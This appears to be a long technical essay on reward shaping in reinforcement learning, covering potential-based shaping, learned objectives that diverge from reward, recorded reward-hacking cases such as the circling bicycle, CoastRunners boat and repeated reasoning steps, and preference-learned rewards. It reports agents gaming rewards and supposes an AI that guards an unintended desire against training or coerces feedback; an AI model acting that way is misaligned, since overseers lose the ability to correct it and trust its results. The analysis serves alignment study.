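Sutton and Barto's advice to reward a chess program only for winning need not rule out all shaping, because they also recommend putting hints into the initial value function. Wiewiora proved that, for a table-based learner, adding a potential is equivalent to doing this. Their advice therefore implies that a state bonus at W would cause trouble and a potential would not, at least where the equivalence holds.

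They are also less strict than the chess example suggests. They recommend the psychologist B. F. Skinner's method of shaping, in which the trainer starts with a reward that the learner can already earn and gradually changes it into the intended one. They describe a simulated glider that failed to learn from a reward for altitude gained by the end of a flight, but learned best from a reward based on the vertical wind at each step. They also report experiments in which a learner with limited abilities served its designer's goal better by pursuing a different goal. They suggest that evolution did something similar when it gave animals a taste for certain foods instead of a concern for nutrition. On this view, an added end can be useful, although it may mislead the learner when the environment changes.

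In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), Turner rejects the assumption that reward should express a goal, and compares a training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws as such, but the treats reliably lead to the behaviour the trainer wants. The trainer doesn't take the treat back when the dog puts its paws down, so no penalty offsets the bonus. Turner's defence of shaping therefore doesn't rely on policy invariance.

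The essay includes a dialogue in which an opponent cites research on shaping rewards without changing which policies are best, and Turner's own theorem about carrying a set of best policies over from one discount factor to another. Turner dismisses all of this, including the theorem, as unhelpful for thinking about alignment. Turner does agree that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because chess is fully observable and has a precise winning condition.

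Turner also expects agents to "terminalize common instrumental values", or turn widely useful means into ends. One suggested route is caching, in which an agent that has often worked out that dying would ruin its plans may store the conclusion that dying is bad and stop deriving it each time. Value can also spread by association. For example, Turner became fond of geese after joining a girlfriend in playing a video game about a goose.

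Applied to the building, Turner's argument predicts that the network may come to value W as an end with or without a potential there, and that policy invariance does not prevent this. The first prediction is plausible, since W is useful on every run. The second needs qualifying, because potential-based terms have zero effect on the average REINFORCE update. If what matters is how each reward changes the network, as Turner argues, a potential should have a lasting effect only where training departs from that average, for instance before the critic has adjusted.

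Turner's earlier essay on reward argued that agents early in training would be unlikely to think about reward, so training wouldn't reinforce such thoughts. In 2025 Turner conceded that a pretrained language model might think about reward from the start. A network that came to value reward itself would count both the positive and negative parts of the shaping term as long as training supplied both, so it would act like the full-difference network.

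### Learned objectives that differ from the reward

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training selects networks by their outputs, so it can't directly distinguish between objectives that produce the same outputs. In their example, the reward depends on a lamp that only a button can turn on, after a ten-second delay. A network that maximises button presses then behaves the same as one that maximises light. They point out that the timing still provides some evidence, since the reward arrives when the lamp lights rather than when the button is pressed.

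A potential can remove this clue. With Φ(W) = 10, entering W gives a reward of 9 and finishing gives 10 − 10 = 0. A network that always goes straight to G therefore gets the same rewards as it would in a building where entering W was the whole task. Only the penalty of 10 for turning back would distinguish the two cases, and the network meets it only if it explores. So the part of the term that guarantees policy invariance is the part a competent network encounters least. This is less of a problem once a critic has learned the potential, because the updates no longer contain it.

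Hubinger and colleagues also describe a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors. If it finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so to have more to sweep. This is another form of the walk between S and W. A potential based on the floor's cleanliness would penalize the robot for scattering dust, but a robot that had absorbed only the reward for sweeping would scatter it anyway.

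Such an objective may survive training for a while. Hubinger and colleagues consider a network that has learned only one way to achieve its objective, a simple one that happens to suit the designer, and later learns a more complicated way that doesn't. Likewise, a network that placed a high value on W might finish every run until it learned that it could go back and forth.

They also argue that networks might acquire such objectives because a network that values a good proxy doesn't have to keep working out why the proxy matters. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Valuing the proxy saves computation only if the proxy is stably linked to the goal, and it saves more in complicated environments.

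This argument predicts some pressure towards valuing W even without shaping, because W always leads to G during training. It also suggests a reason for a network to absorb the full difference. With an accurate potential, an agent can act optimally by looking one step ahead, so a network with little capacity for planning could benefit from absorbing both the reward for entering W and the penalty for leaving it. However, Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour objectives that are simple to represent. Valuing W requires recognising one place, while the full difference also requires keeping track of departures. Valuing only G is simpler still, but the network then has to work out the route.

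Hubinger has since revised the framework. A later definition, reported in Turner's essay, aims for a model with the same goal that the reward function describes. If the reward is for gold coins, the model should care about gold coins as an end. This definition doesn't settle which goal a shaped reward describes. The goal is finishing alone if we infer it from how the reward ranks policies, but it also includes entering W and not leaving if we infer it from the individual payments.

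### How long training should update desires

Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI modelled on the brain, in which one learning process updates beliefs and another, similar to a critic's temporal-difference learning, updates desires from reward. If the second process runs too long, the AI's desires fit the reward so closely that it exploits the reward's mistakes, for example by forcing people to give it positive feedback. If it stops too soon, the AI's desires depend on what it happened to learn first and on how it extends vague concepts to unfamiliar situations.

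The main danger with a potential-based term is stopping training too soon. In the earlier Q-learning example, the first step into W raises the estimate for going there before the agent has ever reached G. If the updates stopped at that point, the network would have a desire to enter W, no aversion to leaving it and no desire for G. With enough varied experience, the penalty for leaving W offsets the reward for entering it, and W is worth entering only for what lies beyond it. With a state bonus, by contrast, further training only confirms that entering W is rewarding.

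Byrnes doubts that stopping training early is a general fix for flawed rewards, because an agent may develop an unintended desire before the intended one. The usual argument for early stopping assumes that a learner picks up the intended pattern first and the errors later. Shaping makes an early unintended desire likely, since its purpose is to reward the agent before it reaches the goal. An AI that understood its own training might also protect such a desire by avoiding experiences that would change it, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't become addicted.

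A reader replying to Byrnes argues that much of human morality comes from culture and reasoning, and that people can come to feel what they first concluded by argument. If networks can do the same, a network might lose its liking for W after inferring that W no longer leads to anything valuable. It might also acquire such a liking from its other training data, without any shaping.

Commenters on *Reward function design: a starter pack* (2025) disagree about a related point. One thinks that maximising its reward is a good property for an AI to have, and the 1999 theorem would apply directly to an AI that did so. Another replies that designing reward functions should be separated more sharply from designing an AI's motivations. If the two are separated, policy invariance is a matter of reward function design, and a designer who has secured it still has to find out whether the network seeks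 W for its own sake.

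## Recorded cases in which a bonus for a means became the goal

Since the 1990s, researchers have described agents that, like the one walking endlessly between S and W, kept collecting a bonus for a useful step and neglected the task that step was meant to serve. In most of these cases, the agent had found a loop that fails the cycle test because its rewards add up to more than 0.

### Loops that paid on every lap

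The best-known case is a simulated bicycle, which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm wanted a program to balance and ride to a distant goal. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) reports that in their first experiments the agent earned a reward when it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and Randløv and Alstrøm noted that their reward function favoured this behaviour. Klassen's slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues quote the passage.

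Circling can earn more than riding to the goal because the agent gets a reward for moving closer but no penalty for moving away. On half of each lap, the bicycle gets closer to the goal by the width of the circle, and on the other half it moves the same distance away. Suppose each metre of approach earns 1. A lap of the smallest circle, which is 40 metres wide, then earns 40, and a lap of the largest, which is 100 metres wide, earns 100. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000 once. The agent earns as much in 25 laps of the smallest circle, and it can keep going.

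If the potential were minus the distance to the goal, with no discounting, the agent would lose in the second half of each lap the reward it had gained in the first. Any route that reached the goal would earn 1,000, however many laps it included. The original reward did not penalize driving away from the goal.

The second classic story, which Ng and colleagues connected with the work of David Andre and Astro Teller, is about a football player that keeps touching the ball. In the version that Parr teaches, the player gets an extra reward for getting the ball and "vibrates" next to it without ever trying to score. If a touch earned 0.01 and a goal earned 1, a player that touched the ball five times a second would earn as much as a goal every 20 seconds. A potential of 0.01 for having the ball would add 0.01 when the player gained it and subtract 0.01 when the player lost it, so repeated touches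 would earn nothing overall.

Andre and Teller's published account, *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), describes no such loop. They used genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining those that score best over whole games, so their players received no reward at each step. Their scoring system ranked six achievements, from getting near the ball up to winning the match, and scaled them so that each outweighed all the lower ones combined. In a longer version of the paper, they specify that the kicking score has a limit and that a player improves it only by making the ball roll out of kicking range, so a player that merely jostled the ball would gain nothing.

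These safeguards may have been a response to an earlier failure, though Andre and Teller don't mention one. Unlike a potential, they never cancel the reward for kicking. If two teams have equal results, the one that kicks more ranks higher. Kicking is therefore still an added goal, but it has too little weight to compete with winning.

The third case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect success in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong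 way, yet its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

On each lap, the agent earned points for knocking down three targets and lost none when they reappeared. A potential equal to the number of targets currently knocked down would have subtracted those points as the targets reappeared, so the lap would have totaled 0 (again without discounting).

DeepMind (2020) presents the boat's reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. But in OpenAI's account, the targets were the only source of reward, and there was no separate reward for finishing. Making the target reward potential-based would therefore have left the agent with no goal unless the designers had also added a reward for finishing.

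Similar loops still occur now that language models write reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for a set of small simulated tasks, then used PPO to train agents on them. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned a high total reward, but it completed the task only about 5% of the time.

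Under this rule, fifty steps forward earn a reward of 1, regardless of where the agent ends up. A potential based on the agent's position would give no net reward for a complete circle, apart from the effect of discounting.

Agents with no shaping succeeded in only 2.3% of runs, so the bonus didn't make this agent any worse. But better shaping could have improved it, since agents with a hand-written reward function succeeded every time.

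Wang and colleagues call the fault reward flooding. The other recurring fault in their audit was misreading the environment, such as using the wrong number for an action. Over ten training runs with separately generated functions, average success on the key-and-door task was 58.3%, with very large differences between runs. It rose to 68.6% when the language model could revise its function after seeing the training results, to 87.6% when it also saw a list of common faults, and to 97.6% when it had both the list and automatic warnings about faults its function seemed to have. The differences between the 87.6% result and both the 68.6% and 97.6% results were not statistically clear.

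In further experiments, three language models received full instructions and the list of faults from the start. Revision then brought no statistically reliable improvement in any of six comparisons. A simple warning against rewarding every step may therefore prevent much of the trouble, though the experiments don't isolate the effect of that warning.

### What the reward already explains

The boat scored more by staying in the lagoon than it could have by completing the course normally, and the bicycle could accumulate reward without limit by riding in circles. Any training method that succeeds in raising the return will tend to produce such behaviour. This proves that the training signal contained an end the designers hadn't intended.

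The boat's behavior doesn't prove that its network would have kept pursuing the targets once they stopped earning points. The network might have valued hitting targets, or the score, or it might have learned only a habit of turning in the lagoon. To find out, someone would have to move the targets or stop them from earning points, then observe whether the boat still sought them out, and OpenAI reported no such test.

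The agent that walked in circles on the grid may not even have preferred the loop to finishing. Unshaped agents almost never completed that task, so this agent may not have finished often enough to learn what finishing was worth.

If an agent kept circling under a potential-based reward, that would be better evidence that the network had learned a new terminal goal, because the agent would get no net reward for completing a loop.

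### Bonuses paid only once

Wang and colleagues distinguish bonuses for every step from one-time bonuses for milestones, such as picking up a key. They make one-time bonuses possible by letting the reward function record what has already happened in the run. A one-time bonus can still change which runs the agent prefers, even though it can't accumulate. Repeated bonuses are more dangerous in tasks that end, because they can favour longer runs or make the agent put off finishing.

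The four-place building shows the difference, if it again has a direct door from S to G worth 9.5.

| Extra reward at W | Finish through W | Walk between S and W forever | Best choice from S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | direct door (9.5) |
| 3 on every entry | 12 | 15.8 | walk between S and W |
| 3 on the first entry only | 12 | 3 | finish through W |
| Potential of 3 | 9 | 0 | direct door (9.5) |

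Giving the bonus only once removes the loop, but visiting W is still a new end, since the agent passes up the better door to do it. The bonus adds at most 3 to a run, which limits the distortion. A designer who knows roughly how much the real alternatives differ can keep the bonus below that difference.

The cycle test doesn't detect this problem if the state records whether the agent has received the bonus. The agent can't return to a state in which it hasn't received the bonus, so no loop can collect it. Leaving discounting aside, the bonus is a difference of potentials, with a potential of 0 before the agent receives it and 3 afterwards. But the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't apply, because the potential is still 3 when the run ends.

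### Progress that survives a crash

Reward functions for autonomous driving show the same fault on a larger scale. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* summarises a review of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, which Knox and four co-authors published in 2023. One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays safely parked. People would prefer the parked car. But if the moving car earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for the crash, it totals 3 and the parked car totals 0. Of the nine reward functions that allowed this check, seven gave the crashing car the higher total.

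One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward is a weighted sum of changes in several quantities, including distance covered along the route, speed, collision damage and the car's overlap with the pavement. Without discounting, changes like these add up to 0 around any loop, so the car can't gain reward by driving in circles the way the bicycle did. But a car that crashes halfway keeps its reward for the distance covered, and the penalty for damage has a tiny weight.

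A potential-based version would set the potential to 0 wherever the run ended. In the simple example, the crash would then cancel the 4 points for progress, and the car would finish with −1, less than the parked car. A car that arrived safely would also lose its points for progress, so the designer would have to add a separate reward for arrival, which the progress was supposed to lead to.

The review also counted how often researchers shape their rewards and what precautions they take. Thirteen of the 19 papers included shaping, for example for staying near the centre of the lane or keeping away from other vehicles. Knox and the co-authors studied eight of those papers in full:

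- None separated the shaping terms from the true reward.
- None used a recognised safe method or discussed whether the shaping was safe.
- Two acknowledged that they used shaping, and one mentioned that it could do harm.

Parr wrote in lecture slides that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping", but none of these driving papers appears to reflect that change.

The review assessed reward functions by calculation and didn't observe cars trained on them. A reward function that gives a higher return for crashing than for staying parked may still give its highest return for arriving safely, so a capable driver needn't crash. The flaw matters when the car has to decide whether to make a risky trip at all.

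Such flaws are easy to miss because of how designers choose rewards. All eight research teams who described their process to the reviewers had worked by trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the reward. In a separate survey, 92% of 24 experienced practitioners had done the same. Knox reports that the best reward function for one learning method can be inferior with another. A loop that lets an agent collect reward repeatedly could therefore remain in a published reward function because the algorithm used for testing never found it.

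Knox recommends writing a reward for outcomes first, then adding any shaping as a separate function and tracking both totals during training. If a bonus had become the goal, the shaped return would rise while the original return stayed flat or fell. The designer can't see this difference when the reward is a single combined function.

### Repeated steps in reasoning

Language models can collect a bonus repeatedly by writing more text. Some training methods use a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a model's reasoning. The intended end is a correct answer, and the bonus rewards good steps towards it. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao et al., 2024) reports that these scores led to severe exploitation, because a model could reach a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps. If each step earned 0.8 and a correct answer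 earned 1, twenty redundant steps would add 16.

The model only adds to its text, so it never returns to an earlier state and there is no cycle to check. One can still compare two answers that reach the same conclusion to the same question, one with the repeated steps and one without. The answer with the repeated steps receives 16 more in reward.

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, which can be combined. The first, Clip, caps the scores so that most steps receive 0 and only poor ones receive a negative reward. An extra step then never increases the total reward, though a model might avoid penalties by writing too few steps. The second, Delta, replaces the scores with differences between adjacent steps. Twenty steps with equal scores have differences of 0, so repeating them adds no reward.

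When Delta's differences are added up over a whole answer, the intermediate scores cancel and only the scores at the ends remain, which caps the total. But the model can influence those remaining scores because it writes the steps that receive them, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't apply. Delta therefore removes the extra reward for repetition but doesn't ensure that the best answers stay the same.

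Later methods also use differences. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) estimates average accuracy at each step of the reasoning and rewards the change from one step to the next. Rewarding the average itself would never penalise a useless step, because average accuracy can't be negative. But many steps leave the accuracy unchanged, so rewarding the change makes the reward sparse again. To fill the gaps, the method looks a limited number of steps ahead and gives an earlier step reduced credit for a later change.

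Passing credit back to earlier steps partly undoes the protection. Suppose the credit halves with each step back, and accuracy rises by 0.4 after two steps that changed nothing. Those two steps earn 0.1 and 0.2 and the third earns 0.4, for a total of 0.7 from an improvement of 0.4. A model could in principle earn more by padding its answer just before an improvement, but only within the credit window.

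*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still lists Clip and Delta as protections against repetition and excessive length, alongside penalties on the length of each step. Unlike a difference of scores, a length penalty leaves the reward for a repeated step in place and adds a second goal, brevity, that competes with it. The outcome then depends on how the designer weights the two.

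## Evidence from rewards inferred from human choices

In the recorded cases, designers or game makers wrote the rewards by hand, but many reward functions now come from data. People choose between pairs of examples, and a program infers rewards that would explain their choices. This can also turn a means into an end, because people choose things for what they lead to. Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. An assistant that learns from her choice needs to distinguish these cases, because only in the second should it look for a healthier ice cream.

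In the usual method, which Van Roy traces to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, a person sees two clips, each a short stretch of a run, and picks the better one. The learner assumes that the person adds up the rewards in each clip and picks clip A over clip B with probability

σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99%. The learner then adjusts its rewards until these probabilities match the choices.

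Van Roy illustrates the weakness of this assumption with a robot on a grid whose only reward is for reaching a treasure. Two clips that both stop short of the treasure have a total reward of 0, so under the assumption a person should have no preference between them. People would prefer the clip in which the robot walks towards the treasure, and the learner can fit that preference only by assigning reward to steps along the way.

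### A slight confusion of reward with value

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. They judge a policy by its average reward per step because runs never end.

- In the common state the reward is 0. Each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε.
- At the instrumental goal the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on.
- At the terminal goal the reward is a large number M. The next step always leads back to the common state.

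Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose the agent trains on a proxy, an imperfect substitute for the true reward, that gives 1 at the instrumental goal instead of −1. The full circuit earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay there, which is the worst policy for the person. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 at the instrumental goal has the same effect.

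To measure such mistakes, Marklund and colleagues compare the proxy with both the reward r and the value function V*. When runs never end, V* measures how much more than the average an agent will collect from a given state onwards. If V* is 0 in the common state, it is 18.63 at the instrumental goal and 19.81 at the terminal goal. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

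for some positive number c and some number k, which allow for a different scale and zero point. The degree β is above 0 and at most 1, and at 1 the proxy is value alone. A mixture with β = 0.1 gives the instrumental goal 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.63 = 0.96 and the terminal goal 19.98, which is almost exactly the proxy above.

They prove in their first theorem that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best for the proxy averages −1. Roughly, staying at the instrumental goal is best for the proxy once β exceeds 1/M + ε. This threshold is 0.06 in the worked example and 0.002 if M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000.

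The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can linger in states with high value and little reward. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on a proxy that rewards getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves, so the program might repeat the one-minute exercise forever. They also concede that their definition is probably too strict for real proxies, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

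### Learning value in place of reward

The second theorem gives conditions under which the usual method completely conflates reward with value, so that the learned reward equals people's value function plus a constant. It assumes that people score a clip by adding the value of its last state to the rewards they see, while the learner assumes they count only the rewards. The learner also attaches rewards to states. Each comparison is between two one-step clips that start in the same state, and the comparisons are unlimited in number and varied enough to link all the states.

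For the proof, suppose two clips start in state s, one ending in u and the other in v. The reward at s cancels, so people pick the first clip with probability σ(V(u) − V(v)). The learner's formula gives this probability as σ(r̂(u) − r̂(v)). The two probabilities match only if r̂(u) − r̂(v) = V(u) − V(v), and a chain of such comparisons extends this equality to every pair of states.

The third theorem applies this to the three-state example, with people who judge by V*. The best policy for the learned reward averages −1 whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 1/100. Reaching the terminal goal carries a penalty of 1, so complete conflation leads to this loss even when the goal is barely worth reaching.

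Although the analysis assumes unlimited data, the result doesn't depend on measuring the gap of 18.63 in value between reaching the instrumental goal and remaining in the common state. No real dataset is large enough to measure that gap, because people would choose to remain in the common state only about once in 120 million comparisons. The gap between the two goals is only 1.19, which a learner can estimate from a modest number of choices. Given that gap, staying at the instrumental goal wins as long as its learned reward is more than about 0.012 above that of the common state.

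With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that this still leads to severe misalignment, but they prove it only for the one-step case.

### The same values paid as a difference

V* does no harm if the designer adds its changes to the true reward. Moving from the common state to the instrumental goal then adds 18.63, moving on to the terminal goal adds 1.19, and returning to the common state subtracts 19.81, so a circuit adds 0 apart from rounding. Over N steps, the total added is V*(last state) − V*(first state), which is always between −19.81 and 19.81. Over 1,000 steps, this averages at most 0.02 per step in either direction, and the average approaches 0 as the run gets longer. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets nothing extra, because its state doesn't change.

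| Reward used in training | Full circuit, average per step | Staying at the instrumental goal, average per step |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.19 | −1 |
| True reward, but 1 at the instrumental goal | 0.21 | 1 |
| V* of the present state | 0.38 | 18.63 |
| True reward plus the change in V* | 0.19 | −1 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −1.19 |

As in the four-place building, rewarding the agent for the level of V* does severe harm, but rewarding it for changes in V* does none. The optimal advantage in the last row is the true reward plus the change in V*, minus the best average reward of 0.19. The advantage matters here because people's choices may reveal it instead of the value.

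### Judging decisions instead of positions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, start from a different account of how people choose. They assume that people prefer the clip with less regret, which is the amount by which the agent fell short of the best it could have done:

regret = V*(first state) − [rewards in the clip + V*(last state)]

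When chance affects the moves, the regret measure corrects for luck so that it reflects only the decisions. Two clips from a task that gives a reward of −1 per step show how regret differs from total reward. Both clips last two steps and total −2, but one follows the best route and the other has a regret of 4. A person who only added up rewards would be indifferent between them.

If people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by total reward, the function that fits their choices is the optimal advantage. This is the original reward shaped with Φ = V*, so an agent that treats it as a reward still has the same best policies. The agent can find them by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward, so its discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

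Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the usual method works so well even though it describes human choice poorly. They still think it is a mistake to use the advantage as a reward, since an agent that has the advantage could take the highest-scoring action in each state with no further training.

### Errors in a learned advantage

A learned advantage is approximate, and its errors can add new terminal values. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't reveal a constant added to every step, because both clips gain the same amount. But such a constant can change the best policy when runs can end. In the four-place building, adding 1.2 to every reward made walking around forever better than finishing.

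Knox and colleagues tested such errors on small grids with a simulated judge that chose by regret. They compared an agent that used the learned function as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action. They predicted that the reward-using agent would never end a run if some loop had a positive total, and would always end it if every loop had a negative total. The two agents performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on 90 grids, and 73 of those differences went in the predicted direction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

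When the experimenters shifted the learned scores so that the best action in every state scored 0, the two agents performed equally well on all 90 grids. The experimenters advise against this shift in practice, because it could change which policies are best if people had judged by reward alone.

Their preferred remedy is to let clips continue past the end of a run, with blank steps that are worth 0. A clip with one real step and one blank step then contains the constant error once, while a clip with two real steps contains it twice, so people's choices between them provide evidence about the error. On 30 grids, this brought the best actions' scores closer to 0 at every dataset size, though not all the way. It greatly improved the agents that used the learned function as a reward. In a separate test on 100 grids, Q-learning learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 noise-free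 choices than from the true reward.

All these choices came from a simulated judge, so the experiments test what happens if people choose by regret. Knox and colleagues rely on their own 2022 study for evidence that people do, because regret fitted real human choices better than total reward did in that study. That result supports the view that people consider more than the rewards in a clip, and Marklund and colleagues also assume this.

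### Whether people subtract the starting value

The two accounts agree that people take future reward into account and that the usual learner mistakes this for reward in the present. They differ over whether people also consider how good the agent's position was at the start of the clip:

- Marklund and colleagues: score = rewards in the clip + V*(last state)
- Knox and colleagues: score = rewards in the clip + V*(last state) − V*(first state)

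If two clips start in the same state, the subtracted value is the same for both and cancels so, leaving chance aside, the two formulas predict the same choices. The theorem about learning value uses only such clips. Its learner, which can attach rewards only to states, would therefore also recover V* from people who judge by regret.

The formulas predict different choices when the clips start in different states. Suppose one clip shows the agent waiting at the instrumental goal and another shows it choosing to wait in the common state. The formula of Marklund and colleagues scores the first clip 17.63 higher and predicts that people will almost always pick it. The regret formula rates waiting at the instrumental goal as the worse decision by 1 and predicts that people will pick the other clip 73% of the time.

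A more flexible learner can give every action in every state its own reward. From one-step clips with varied starting points, it recovers r + V*(next state) if people judge as Marklund and colleagues assume, and r + V*(next state) − V*(current state) if they judge by regret. Subtracting the current state's value makes the added term potential-based. For this learner, whether the learned reward adds a new end therefore depends on whether people give an agent less credit when it started in a good position.

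Van Roy describes a way to avoid relying on this, which he and Marklund proposed in 2024. The learner fits a reward function and a value function at the same time, so that the value function can account for anticipation instead of the reward function. Some ambiguity remains, because adding a potential-based term to the reward and subtracting the same potential from the value function changes a clip's score only by the potential of its first state, which cancels if both clips start in the same state. This ambiguity doesn't affect which policies are best.

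### How people reward a learner

Experiments on teaching suggest that people don't follow either formula closely. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A dog had to follow a path from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right and keep out of a four-tile garden. Each person saw 24 moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

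A dog that walked up the path and back through the garden to its starting point would have gained an average of 1.20 per lap. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of these and later experiments, reports that 36 of the 39 people had created at least one loop with a positive total. When asked, 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing.

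Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate which actions are correct, and don't expect the learner to accumulate them. Such feedback is closer to an advantage than to a reward, but it is shifted upward, because people praise the correct action, whose advantage would be 0. In the experiments by Knox and colleagues, this kind of error lets an agent accumulate reward by going in loops.

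The average also obscures two groups of about equal size. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Sixteen rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. A dog could collect that reward indefinitely by pacing back and forth on the path, so these people were in effect giving a state bonus.

The loops earned less reward as training went on. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a dog whose improvement the experimenters had scripted. When the dog walked the loop on the eighth and last day, it gained 0.67 on average. In a longer version, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, and its average gain was 0.19, not clearly different from 0. People still rewarded correct steps along the path, but less than before. A reward function fitted to their early feedback would miss this change.

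In three further experiments, each with 180 people, participants taught real learning algorithms. Some algorithms maximised the feedback as a reward, while others treated it as evidence about which actions the teacher considered correct. People taught both kinds to stay mostly on the path, but only the learners that treated feedback as evidence consistently went into the house. Among the reward maximisers, those that planned ahead were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at exploiting the loops. People didn't reduce their rewards for intermediate steps more when a learner exploited them than when it didn't. Every algorithm could learn the task from simulated teachers that gave a large reward only for entering the house and punished mistakes.

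These people gave feedback on single moves, but reward learning usually relies on comparisons between clips, so the results are indirect evidence about what those comparisons contain.

### The agent at the top of the ladder

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games using comparisons between 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. Their reward network received the screen but not the agent's action, so it could attach rewards only to states, like the learner in the theorem.

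The human judges were told to consider only the outcomes visible in a clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where agents got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the judges also penalised the character's death, which doesn't reduce the game score. In three of the nine games, agents trained on human choices did clearly worse than agents trained on the choices of a simulated judge that counted game points. They did better only in *Beamrider*, where Ibarz and colleagues suspect that the judges' shaping helped.

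Marklund and colleagues describe one of the study's agents in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This resembles their three-state example, because the agent can complete the level only once but can stand on the ladder indefinitely. They attribute the failure to a learned reward function that gave reward for anticipated success.

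Such a reward could come from human foresight, but the learner could also produce it alone. The network learns only which clip was better overall, so it may assign some of the credit for reaching the key to the screens just before. That could happen even with a simulated judge that never looks ahead, which most of the experiments used. The ladder example is therefore good evidence that a learned reward can assign value to means as if they were ends, but weaker evidence about how people choose.

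Ibarz and colleagues also froze trained reward networks and used them to train new agents from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. They found no such lasting exploitation when feedback continued during training, because the judge could mark down bad behaviour as it appeared. Continued feedback would correct an agent that waits on a ladder only if the judge objects to waiting in a good position, as someone who judges by regret would.

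### Scores for chat models

Knox and colleagues apply their account to the training of chat models such as ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Llama 2. A network learns to score replies from people's choices, and training then steers the model towards the highest-scoring reply. This training ignores later turns of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. On the usual interpretation, this requires two doubtful assumptions: that people judge only the immediate reward of a reply, and that the reply's effect on later turns doesn't matter.

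If people choose by regret, neither assumption is necessary. The score is then the reply's advantage, which already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is the best policy for the whole conversation. The training code would be the same under either interpretation.

The difference matters if a developer adds up scores over several turns. When people compare replies to the same prompt, their choices determine only how much better one reply is than another. They leave the zero point for each prompt undetermined, and over many turns these zero points can act as a state bonus. Suppose a tutoring model can finish a lesson with a reply that scores 1, or stall with one that scores 0.5. Ten stalling replies would total 5, so the model would score higher by stalling than by finishing immediately. If the developer first subtracts the score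 of the best available reply, as an advantage would, finishing scores 0 and each stalling reply scores −0.5.

For training over several turns, Knox and colleagues recommend learning a reward function on the assumption that people choose by regret. They acknowledge that this is difficult for language models, because the known method must re-estimate the optimal advantage whenever the learned reward changes.

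## Controlled experiments on what shaped agents learn and pursue

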